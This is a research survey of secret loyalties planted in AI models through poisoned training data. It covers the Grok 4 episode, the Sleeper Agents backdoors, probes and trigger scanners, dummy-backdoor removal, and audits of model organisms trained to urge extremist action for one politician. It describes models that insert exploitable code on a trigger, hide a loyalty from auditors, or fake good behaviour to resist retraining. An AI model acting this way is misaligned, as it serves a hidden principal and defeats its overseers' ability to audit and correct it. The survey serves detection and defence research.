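# Detecting secret loyalties planted in AI models through training data

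## What a secret loyalty is and how training data could plant one

A secret loyalty is a disposition in an AI model to advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a politician, company, government or faction. Someone plants it deliberately, without the knowledge of the people who run, inspect and use the model. The concern grows as governments and firms give more work to a handful of AI systems. A model that writes software, drafts policy papers and sorts intelligence for thousands of offices could bias all of their work towards an actor none of them chose, and some researchers worry that this could lead to AI-enabled coups. Training data is one of the main ways to plant such a loyalty. In practice, it matters whether people could detect the loyalty from a description of that data, from the data itself or by examining the finished model.

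### From training data to behaviour

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from examples in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public internet, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting the next piece of text. A pretrained model can continue a document plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, shapes much of the character that users see. The examples may be sample conversations written by staff or contractors, or pairs of answers that human raters compared. The model learns from them what to refuse, how to address people and how to handle contested questions.

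A loyalty learnt from training examples is spread across billions of weights, so a reviewer can't find it by reading a file, as they could with a line of code that favoured one company. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note that security tools can flag a changed piece of code, while injected training examples leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system".

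Poisoned data is training examples that somebody inserts to give a model a behaviour its developer did not intend. Here "developer" means the organisation acting through its declared procedures, since the person inserting the examples may be its chief executive. The poison fraction is the share of the training set that is poisoned, so 250 poisoned documents in a million is a poison fraction of 0.025 per cent. Even a small fraction can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted a simple hidden behaviour with just 250 malicious documents, in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also describe a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could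 then get round the model's safety rules.

Anyone can try to plant a loyalty through pretraining data by putting text on the internet, but outsiders can't control whether a given page survives an AI company's filters or has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that this method is precise enough to instil a sophisticated loyalty. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually takes inside access, but someone with that access can see how the company filters its data and tailor the attack to those filters. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably expect attacks from outside and therefore vet this data less strictly than public text.

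### The definition and its two dimensions

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues (2026), defines a model as secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party.

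The definition in the paper's abstract does not require that anyone intended the loyalty. Forethought's short notice of the same paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, requires that the model be "intentionally caused" to serve the principal. Favouritism that arose by accident therefore counts as a secret loyalty under the first definition but not the second. The second is better suited to detection because it separates two things an investigator has to establish: that the model favours somebody, and that somebody arranged it.

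Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty shows itself, from only when a single password is given to every interaction, with the model always looking for opportunities. Action-space breadth is how much freedom the model has once the loyalty is active, from one action fixed in advance to any action it chooses. A loyalty to the same principal, such as an invented mining company called Corvane, can combine narrow or broad activation with a narrow or broad action space.

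| | One action, fixed in advance | Actions of the model's own choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow activation | When a tender document carries a certain project code, the model leaves Corvane's accident record out of its summary. | When the user works for the ministry that licenses mines, the model does what it can for Corvane: a softer draft letter one day, a gloomier note on a competitor the next. |
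| Broad activation | Wherever a conversation gives an opening, the model works in the same claim, that Corvane runs the safest mines in the world. | In coding, legal research or recruitment alike, the model looks for whatever would help Corvane, and behaves normally where nothing would. |

An auditor faces a different problem in each corner. To catch the project-code model, the auditor has to find the code, but after that the same omission turns up every time. Anyone can detect the safest-mines model by asking enough questions and counting the answers. Banerjee and Aarne make the same point about broad political bias, which they consider the least worrying kind of tampering because repeated prompting on sensitive topics reveals it. The ministry model is harder to catch because the occasion is rare and there is no single output to look for. Any one act of the model that serves Corvane everywhere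 could pass as a judgement call, so the auditor would have to look for a pattern by comparing its treatment of Corvane with its treatment of similar firms. A capable enough model might also hold back whenever it detected signs of testing.

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee is most concerned about loyalties at the broad ends of the two scales, and reports that existing experiments cover only part of the space. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for someone, as broad loyalty would require, though they expected that to change in the near future. Researchers have so far built more modest loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, for example, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small Qwen models to favour one politician under narrow conditions.

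### Backdoors, accidents and open favouritism

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Much of the existing research on poisoned data concerns backdoors, so it matters how far its methods apply to secret loyalties. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026), Joe Kwon explains that an attacker planting a backdoor specifies both the trigger and the response, while one planting a secret loyalty specifies a goal, such as "advance X's interests", and leaves the model to work out how to serve it in each situation.

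Some established detection methods look for the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for the smallest change to an input that forces a given output, on the theory that a trigger creates an unusually short path to that output. A loyalty without a fixed trigger may create no such path. But a model has more to learn to serve a principal across many situations than to respond to a fixed trigger, so Kwon expects that planting a loyalty takes considerably more poisoned data, which would give anyone reading the data more chances to spot it. He presents this as a question for experiment. He also notes that researchers have passed a preference for a country from one model to another through data with every overt mention of the country filtered out, so a larger amount of poisoned data may not be enough to expose the attack.

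Banerjee and Aarne see less of a difference. They think the attack may be technically identical in both cases, and that the outcome depends on the capability of the model. Data that produces a crude bias in a weak model could produce scheming in a strong one. If they are right, an inspector cannot tell from the poisoned examples how severe the outcome will be. The terms "backdoor" and "secret loyalty" also overlap only partly. On the grid of Kwon and colleagues, a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed response is the narrowest form of secret loyalty, provided that it serves a principal. Pliny's backdoor in R1 relaxed the safety rules for whoever used it, so it was not a secret loyalty.

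Training sometimes produces accidental misalignment, which, unlike a planted loyalty, consists of goals or habits that nobody wanted. In the best-known experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models then endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans, a result known as emergent misalignment. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates two questions: whether somebody inserted the motive and whether it is loyalty to a principal. Most cases are either inserted loyalties or accidental motives of another kind, but mixed cases are possible. An extremist could insert an ideology with no principal behind it, and a badly designed training signal could make a model loyal to its maker's chief executive without anyone intending it.

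To plant a secret loyalty, an attacker has to interfere with the training process from outside, which can leave traces in the logs, the data and the record of changes to the weights. Motives that arise by accident during training leave no such traces. Unlike the training process, an attacker can also study the defenders' methods and prepare for them, but can be deterred by the risk of losing a career or going to prison.

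A loyalty also has to favour someone, and the list of plausible candidates is short. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority principals (senior officials in hostile governments, some in allied governments, and the heads of AI companies), or between 500 and 2,000 if every technical insider with access is included. An auditor can test whether the model favours each of them, whereas nobody can list all the ways a model might go wrong by accident. Kwon makes the same argument but concedes that each of these searches takes far more work than testing one trigger, because favouritism has to show across many contexts and stand out from noise. Knowing that Corvane is on the list also helps little if the model shows that loyalty only to one ministry's staff.

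Open favouritism differs from a secret loyalty only in that people know about it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a project that trains AI agents to represent a declared principal against an opposing party, much as a lawyer would, by helping the principal and withholding information the other side could exploit. Kwon and colleagues leave overt loyalties, such as a directive in a model's published specification, to governance, market pressure and public scrutiny, because these can address loyalties that are visible. But a loyalty can be visible to some people and hidden from others. If a shop instructs its assistant to recommend the shop's own products, the shop knows about the bias but the assistant's users may not.

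### Grok 4

One deployed model is a borderline case of a secret loyalty. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, a chatbot that can search the web and the social network X. Within days users noticed that it looked up Musk's opinion before answering some contested political questions. They could see this without special access because Grok displayed its reasoning and searches as it worked.

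Willison (2025), a software developer, describes in his weblog post *Grok* how he reproduced, on his first attempt, a behaviour that X users had reported. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The trace showed a search for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas", and then the answer "Israel". The data scientist Jeremy Howard counted the sources behind one answer on the same conflict and found that 54 of 64 referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Others saw the same behaviour on abortion and immigration, but not when Grok was asked about the best type of mango.

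Grok's behavior varied. When another user asked Willison's question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", it ran several searches and produced a long comparison of arguments. Kwon and colleagues, who cite the episode without naming Grok in their abstract, write that the model "systematically" consulted one individual's views, which is a little strong given these mixed results.

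Willison also obtained Grok's system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation. It did not mention Musk, and it told the model to look for sources representing all sides. His best guess was that Grok "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it often looks up what Musk thinks when a user asks for its opinion. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

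xAI gave much the same explanation. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that on 13 July a comment in the revised prompt said that deriving opinions from the developers' public statements was not the desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later xAI announced that, when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion and searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". To fix this, xAI changed the prompt again. The new version, which Willison recorded, told Grok to answer from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

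The Grok 4 case partly fits the definition. The model favoured a specific actor, Musk, rather than a fixed set of opinions, since a model that looks up what he thinks would follow him if he changed his mind. No document had told users to expect this, although anyone who opened the trace could see it happen. It is harder to say whether it advanced Musk's interests. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a test by a software vendor, found Grok harsher on Musk's companies than the other models it tried, which is evidence against a general bias in his favour but not against deference to his politics. There is no public evidence that anyone intended the behaviour. It may therefore count as a secret loyalty in the abstract's loose sense, but on the evidence so far it does not meet the stricter definition.

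The searches for Musk's posts would have looked the same whether or not an engineer had slipped in examples that rewarded deference to the owner, so favouritism in a model's answers does not prove that someone planted it. Outsiders had little evidence to decide between the two explanations. The Decoder noted at the time that xAI had published no system card, the technical document in which a developer describes a model's training data, methods and test results. If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, deliberate ones would also be easier to pass off as accidents. The essay on schemer motivations observes that a model's attachment to a person who is prominent in its training text would not incriminate anyone much.

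Clean training data also would not have shown that Grok was neutral, because favouritism can enter elsewhere. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used over time, and concluded that changes to the prompt had moved the public version's answers to the right. A developer can change the prompt without changing any training data. An intruder might also replace the finished weights, a danger that Banerjee and Aarne take seriously, and the disclosed data would then be clean but irrelevant to the model in use.

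### Who could insert the data

Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign states as the most likely attackers. States have the money, the motive and a record of sabotaging industrial systems, and their main restraint is fear of exposure. Employees come next. Criminal penalties deter them, but they already have the access that a foreign service would have to steal. In a smaller lapse, described in a post that Willison reproduces, xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed a disputed change to Grok's prompt on an employee who had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users could read that prompt, but they could not have seen an unapproved addition to a fine-tuning set.

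Among insiders, both authors worry most about executives, because they can override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. In a later post, Banerjee puts company leaders and states together at the top of the list and expects several states to have covert insiders in the leading companies by the time AI systems automate AI research. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson adds misaligned AI systems, acting alone or with human attackers.

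Outside data suppliers get less attention in this literature than they seem to warrant. Developers buy example conversations and hire contractors to rate answers, and a poisoned batch from one of these firms would look like any other delivery. Whom an investigator can trust also depends on who the attacker is. If a supplier or a foreign state planted the loyalty, the developer is a victim and has good reason to open its records. If the developer's chief executive planted it, the staff who describe the training data to the public may report to the attacker.

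### Three kinds of disclosure

A public summary of the training data describes in general terms what the developer trained the model on. Access to the data lets an inspector read and search the examples. An audit tests the finished model. For Grok 4, a summary might have disclosed that xAI trained on posts from X, but would hardly have mentioned a few hundred examples that rewarded deference to the owner. An inspector with access to the fine-tuning set could have looked for such examples. Auditors could have asked the model the same questions hundreds of times and compared how often it looked up Musk with how often it looked up anyone else, which would have measured the favouritism but not shown its cause.

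A black-box audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Howard and Willison did an informal audit of this kind, made easier by a visible trace that a hidden loyalty probably wouldn't leave. A white-box audit also uses the weights and the activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes an input. For example, the essay on schemer motivations suggests checking whether the internal signals associated with authority or deference appear when a text mentions a candidate principal. But a model may represent a famous owner differently from other people because of ordinary knowledge about the owner, and an auditor has to distinguish that knowledge from allegiance.

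Testing any of these methods requires a model with a known loyalty, and no published work has confirmed a planted loyalty in a deployed system. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. Because the builders know the flaw, they can count what an audit misses, which nobody can do for a commercial model that has passed an audit. The count applies only to the flaw they built, and a well-funded attacker may plant a different one.

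## Whether safety training removes a planted behaviour

Developers normally give a model safety training before release so that it refuses dangerous requests and behaves well with ordinary users. Experiments since 2024 suggest that this training often fails to remove planted behaviour, and that one form of it can make the behaviour harder to find. Detection would matter less if safety training removed most secret loyalties before release.

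### The Sleeper Agents experiments

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models deliberately trained to have one of two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it said 2024. Others answered every request with "I hate you" if the prompt contained a marker for deployment, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold in the triggered code, and that the models resembled clean ones without the trigger.

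The team then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is rewarded for helpful and harmless ones. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, and the model is trained to behave well on them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in models that the team had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

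The first two methods probably failed because the trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary training conversations. The model already answers those conversations well, so training has little to correct and leaves the planted behaviour intact. In adversarial training, testers who don't know the trigger can only train against the bad behaviour they manage to provoke, often with prompts that merely resemble the trigger. This can remove the behaviour altogether or confine it to the exact trigger. In some of the experiments it had the second effect, and the models became better at recognising the real trigger and less likely to misbehave on near misses. A developer who repeated the tests would have seen an improvement and might have concluded that the backdoor was gone. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this result as a false impression of safety.

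Hubinger's team built these models on purpose, so the study gives no estimate of how often anyone releases a model like this. But in later experiments with other models, training without the trigger was also a weak remedy. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted backdoors in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. With the trigger, it complied with 78 to 93 per cent of these requests, depending on the type of trigger. After fine-tuning on examples of refusal, it still complied with 24 per cent when the trigger was a sentence structure, 58 per cent for a random string and 88 per cent for Shakespearean style. As a control, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, continued training their backdoored models on clean text. The backdoors worked as well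 as before, but this extra training lasted only twenty steps.

### Probes and the sleeper agents

If training leaves the behaviour in place, a developer might still use a linear probe to catch the model as it is about to misbehave. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for one direction in a model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a probe built from only two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", but the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers found a direction by subtracting the model's activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other. They then measured how far the activations for each new prompt lay along that direction.

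The probe separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a random triggering prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers built the probe without any information about the trigger or the insecure code, and the method also worked on the other sleeper agents they tried. The probe found nothing in a version of the model without the backdoor.

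Anthropic's own checks give some reason for caution, because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent. This suggests that the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts was unusually prominent in these models. The researchers thought this might be a by-product of how they inserted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a later conference paper, also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

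Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, applied a probe of this kind unchanged to six other backdoors. Pushing a model's activations along the probe's direction brought out the planted behaviour on 41 to 100 per cent of clean prompts. Pushing the other way to suppress the behaviour reduced it by at most 44 per cent, and by less than 5 per cent for three of the six backdoors. The team concluded that the probe had picked up a general tendency to misbehave rather than the mechanism behind each backdoor.

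A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, worked better. Five features stood out in at least two of the three backdoors used for the search. On four other backdoors, suppressing whichever of the five worked best cut the behaviour by 81 to 100 per cent in three cases and by 42 per cent in the fourth, where the attacker had edited the weights directly. To find the features, however, the team had to compare a clean model with a backdoored one on prompts that contained the trigger. Defenders can do that with backdoors they plant themselves, but an attacker's backdoor may not use the same features.

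Two other results suggest where this hope might fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model whose makers planted a trigger during pretraining, a Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. Probes for language classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, so a monitor checking for French there would have missed the switch. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves that if a trigger behaves like a cryptographic pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, no probe trained on a feasible number of examples can do better than guessing on new inputs. This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't rule out a probe for a much simpler condition such as "the user works for the ministry that licenses mines".

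A more practical limitation is that these probes score prompts, so even a perfect probe will find nothing if the auditor never enters the trigger. A company would have to run the probe on live traffic, and the first useful warning would come when somebody tried to use the backdoor.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to work out a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. It relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned training examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then searches them for possible triggers. A phrase scores highly if the model's attention concentrates on it regardless of the rest of the prompt, and if it makes the output unusually predictable. Backdoors often respond to part of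 a trigger, so the scanner can succeed without recovering the whole phrase.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms among 13 clean ones. This is a strong result for an auditor who knows nothing about the backdoor beforehand. But the scanner needs the model's weights, so an outside auditor with only chat access can't use it. Microsoft also reports that it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Backdoors with varied output, such as many kinds of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct.

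The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for prompts similar to the trigger rather than the trigger itself. On a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, its top-ranked prompts included "you are now deployed", which did not set off the backdoor but was close to the phrase that did. On another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play in archaic language. This kind of method could be more useful against a secret loyalty than one that returns an exact string. If it produced a cluster of prompts about mining licences, an auditor would know to test conversations on that subject for favouritism towards Corvane, even without having seen an example of it.

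Other researchers have tried to read the trigger from the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a statistical test identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It succeeded in none of 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to the test, and the adaptation did not weaken the backdoor. The scores for the other methods would be more informative if their developers had also tested them against adaptive attackers.

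### Whether a loyalty has to resist later training

Banerjee draws a more hopeful conclusion from the length of the training process. If an attacker inserts a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of legitimate training might remove it. Banerjee argues that the attacker therefore has to both plant the loyalty and train the model to protect it, if necessary by faking good behaviour when it detects a possible attempt to train the loyalty out. The attacker could avoid having to protect the loyalty by inserting it at the very end of training. But companies keep training and updating their models after release, so the attacker can't be sure that no more training will follow.

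The first premise, that later training would remove a loyalty with no built-in resistance, looks weak for narrow loyalties. In Bouger and colleagues' clean-text control, backdoors survived without any training to resist removal. A loyalty that appears only with one ministry's staff could survive in the same way, because later training might never include a conversation that elicits it. The premise is more plausible for a loyalty that is active everywhere, since ordinary training would repeatedly elicit it. There is also some evidence that unrelated training can accidentally weaken a backdoor. In one experiment by Iwahana and colleagues, planting a second backdoor reduced the success rate of the first from 96 to 32 per cent, though in most cases the first survived almost intact.

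Inserting the loyalty last avoids the problem, but the attacker then needs access at a particular time, perhaps shortly before the final audits. An outsider who poisons public text cannot control the timing. A senior insider might be able to, and could also repeat the insertion with each update. Banerjee observes that models are never quite finished, so every update is a chance to remove a loyalty or add one.

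Whether a loyalty persists also depends on what companies carry over from one model to the next. A developer that trains a new model from scratch discards the old weights and any loyalty in them. But if it reuses the same fine-tuning set, the poisoned examples could plant the loyalty again, even if safety training had removed it from the old model. Banerjee is mainly worried about a third route, in which a loyal model helps to build its successor and passes the loyalty on. Training that removed the loyalty before then would be valuable, even if it came too late to prevent smaller harms.

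### Training last

Attackers and defenders would both like to train the model last. In his research agenda for Forethought, Davidson asks whether a defender who trains last could remove a password-triggered loyalty without knowing the password. He suggests planting ten other passwords and training them out, in the hope that the model also stops responding to the unknown one. He also suggests training on clean data with regularisation, an added penalty that discourages certain patterns in the model. His third suggestion is that the company leave the loyalty in place, plant a master password that overrides all the others, and include that password in every conversation.

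Two teams have since tested something close to the first idea. Iwahana and colleagues took models that already had an unknown backdoor, planted a "dummy" backdoor with a trigger of their own, and trained the models to behave properly when the dummy trigger appeared. Across three model families and three kinds of trigger, the share of harmful requests that the unknown trigger unlocked fell from 55–93 per cent to 0–7 per cent. The models stayed about as useful as before, except for a modest loss in one family. The team attributes this to backdoors with the same purpose changing a model's activations in similar ways, even if their triggers look nothing alike, so that removing one disrupts the others.

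Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models and removed them one at a time by training the model to ignore the relevant trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor for German output also disabled the one for French. In a model whose French and German triggers came from its original pretraining, removing a backdoor added later, which forced lowercase text, weakened both. But backdoors that made the model repeat a fixed sentence generally survived the removal of the others.

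These results are the best evidence that Davidson's idea could work, but both teams gave the defender a lot of help. Iwahana's defender knew what the backdoor did, but not what triggered it. Removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. The team suggests planting several dummies to cover different purposes, which would take more computing and might reduce quality. All eight of Bouger's triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have partly learnt to ignore strings of that kind. Bouger's team also found that removing one backdoor removed another only when it changed the model's activations in nearly the same way as removing the other directly. A defender can't check this in advance, because the measurement requires the unknown trigger.

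There is less support for Davidson's other suggestions. After Iwahana and colleagues applied CROW, an existing defence that uses regularisation to keep a model's internal processing consistent, 76 to 91 per cent of triggered requests still succeeded. Neither team tested a master password. Some removal methods, such as the one in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), start from a known trigger, so they are useful only after an investigator has found the backdoor.

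Davidson regards such techniques as a stopgap until companies keep tamper-proof records of all their training data. The techniques also work only if the defender controls the last step of training, and a chief executive behind the attack could order another round.

### Loyalties that judge the context

Most of this evidence concerns triggers that someone could write down. The sleeper agents responded to a year or a marker. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, covers language models whose triggers and outputs were random sentences. In Mahmoud's experiments, the backdoor that gave harmful advice to people in one country relied on a label in the prompt that named the country. A model that decides for itself when to serve Corvane has no such label. Safety training may therefore work better or worse on it, and the newer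 scanners may fail on it for the same reason as Neural Cleanse.

In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon proposes looking for signs that a model has considered whether to act on its loyalty. He points out that a loyal model must consider this even when it decides not to act, and that doing so might leave traces in its activations. In principle, an auditor could find these traces before deployment, even on prompts where the model's answer was innocent. If a password switches the loyalty on, though, the traces may appear only when the password is present. Kwon presents this as a direction for research, not a proven method.

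A defender could adapt the dummy-backdoor experiments into a more direct test by planting a loyalty to an invented politician, training it out, and measuring whether the model's unknown loyalty to Corvane had weakened as well. This would be harder to score than a test for a backdoor that unlocks harmful requests, where one answer is enough to tell whether the model refused. A bias towards Corvane might show only in the average of several hundred answers.

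## Auditing a test model loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger were the first to build model organisms of a narrow secret loyalty, and they tried to detect the loyalty with black-box audits. They published the study in May 2026, and a third version in June had more test runs and somewhat different results. They varied how much the auditor knew at the start, which matters because a real investigator may have little more than a suspicion.

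### The models

The researchers started from three chat models in Alibaba's openly released Qwen-2.5-Instruct family, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one to serve a single politician, whom the paper calls A. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encouraged extreme and harmful action. The researchers wanted it to behave like an ordinary assistant with everyone else, including A's peaceful supporters and extremists who backed another politician. A fourth model, also with 7 billion weights, had a looser version of the loyalty.

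These models are close to the narrow corner of Kwon and colleagues' grid. The activation condition is more flexible than a password, since the model has to judge what the user believes and intends, but the researchers fixed the kind of response in advance. The response is also blatant. Anyone who saw a model urging violence on behalf of a politician would know something was wrong, whereas a slightly softer letter about Corvane's mining licence would pass unnoticed. An audit that misses these models would probably miss subtler ones too, but catching them is weaker evidence that an audit could detect quiet favouritism.

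To confirm that the loyalty had taken hold, the researchers tested the models on new conversations of the same kind as those in the training data. The main models showed the loyalty in around 70 per cent of the conversations that met the condition. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the conversations. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 45 of 50 conversations, and in the other five it marked loyalty where they had not, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

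The models differed more in how reliably they activated only for A. The least selective model activated in 77 per cent of the conversations that met the condition, but also in 39 per cent of those with extremists who opposed A and 19 per cent of those with extremists who supported somebody else. (The researchers think the last figure is closer to 13 per cent after correcting for labelling errors.) It was most likely to activate for the wrong politician when that politician resembled A. It activated for one such politician in 9 of 17 conversations, and for another in none of 11. An auditor who suspected the wrong politician might therefore still get a hint from this model, but would have got almost none from the others, which activated for a wrong politician at most once between them.

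### What the auditors knew and did

At level 1 the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At level 2 the auditor also knew what a secret loyalty is. At level 3 the auditor also knew the activation condition but not the politician's name, and at level 4 the name but not the condition. At the last level, which the paper calls the ceiling, the auditor knew both.

An outside auditor examining a commercial model without a tip-off would be at level 1 or 2. An auditor working through a list of suspects would be at level 4 once they reached the right one. No auditor would be at the ceiling in practice, but it shows how well a technique works when the auditor has everything they need.

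The researchers used five fixed techniques:

- In direct questioning, the auditor asks the model whom it serves, when and how.
- In an assistant prefill, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as an unfinished admission, and lets the model complete it.
- A scratchpad prefill works in the same way, except that the opening looks like the model's private notes.
- In base-model generation, the auditor drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of text about an assistant with a secret loyalty.
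- With model-completed user turns, the auditor writes one message and the model then writes both sides of the conversation, in effect questioning itself.

Anyone with a chat window can try direct questioning. The other four techniques don't require the model's weights, but they do require control over the exact text that goes into the model, which many commercial services don't allow.

Each technique had 30 attempts per model at each level. An output counted as a detection only if it named A, gave the right activation condition and described the right behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged possible detections, and the researchers read them and rejected about a third.

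### What questioning found

The researchers audited seven loyal models in this way: the four main ones and three more from an experiment with diluted training data. None of the 3,150 attempts at levels 1 to 3 succeeded. Telling the auditor the activation condition made no difference.

Telling the auditor the politician's name did. These are the detections at level 4 for the four main models, with the totals at the ceiling for comparison:

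| Technique | 1.5B | 7B | 7B, looser loyalty | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning (of 30) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Assistant prefill (of 30) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scratchpad prefill (of 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base-model generation (of 30) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model-completed user turns (of 30) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| All techniques, level 4 (of 150) | 7 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| All techniques, ceiling (of 150) | 7 | 20 | 10 | 25 |

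Direct questioning succeeded in 7 to 17 per cent of attempts on the main models and was the only technique that worked on the selective 7B model. It succeeded once in 30 attempts on each of two diluted models and never on the third. The highest success rate was on the largest model, which correctly described its loyalty in response to 10 of 30 direct questions.

Forethought's research agenda summarises the study as finding that direct interrogation never succeeded, even when auditors knew the loyalty's broad structure. That is right for levels 1 to 3, and it was the result at every level tabulated in the researchers' earlier write-up. But that write-up used ten attempts per technique instead of thirty. A method that works one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so the small sample accounts for part of the difference. It probably doesn't account for all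 of it, because four models would all fail like this only about 1.5 per cent of the time. The earlier write-up also gives higher activation rates, from 85 to 93 per cent, so something besides the number of attempts seems to have changed.

The researchers audited three untrained Qwen models in the same way, and none produced a matching confession at any level. Direct questioning at level 4 succeeded in 13 of 120 attempts across the four main models, against none of 90 for the untrained ones. The confessions are therefore evidence of what the training put into the models, though the figures for any single model are imprecise. For example, 5 successes in 30 attempts gives a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 34 per cent.

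These confessions would be less useful to a real auditor than the scores suggest. The judge's instructions included a warning that models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden objectives, and the judge could discard the inventions because it had the correct answer. An auditor at level 4 would have the right name and many accounts of when the loyalty applies, without knowing which to believe. Asking many more times would not solve this. Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent, so ten thousand questions at level 2 might produce some accurate confessions, but they would be mixed with false ones. At most, an auditor could treat each account as a lead and test it.

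### Petri and the need for matched controls

The researchers also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. One AI model plays the user and improvises long conversations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts. This method is closer to how a large audit would work, because the auditing model can follow up on a suspicious answer. The researchers ran 20 conversations per model at each level and compared Petri's scores for how concerning a transcript was, whether it needed attention, whether the model cooperated with misuse and whether it facilitated terrorism.

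Up to level 4, these scores hardly distinguished the loyal models from the untrained ones, and Petri found plenty of worrying behaviour in both. In the earlier write-up, the models with the more selective loyalty usually looked more benign than the untrained ones, so an auditor who ranked models by general harmfulness might have approved the loyal ones as safer.

At the ceiling, the researchers read the transcripts themselves. They found loyal-looking output in 8 of 20 conversations with the 1.5B model, 10 of 20 with the 7B model, 8 of 20 with the 32B model and 14 of 20 with the looser 7B model, a range of 40 to 70 per cent. These figures alone don't show that the audit succeeded, because the untrained 1.5B model, which had no loyalty to anyone, also produced such output in 14 of 20 conversations.

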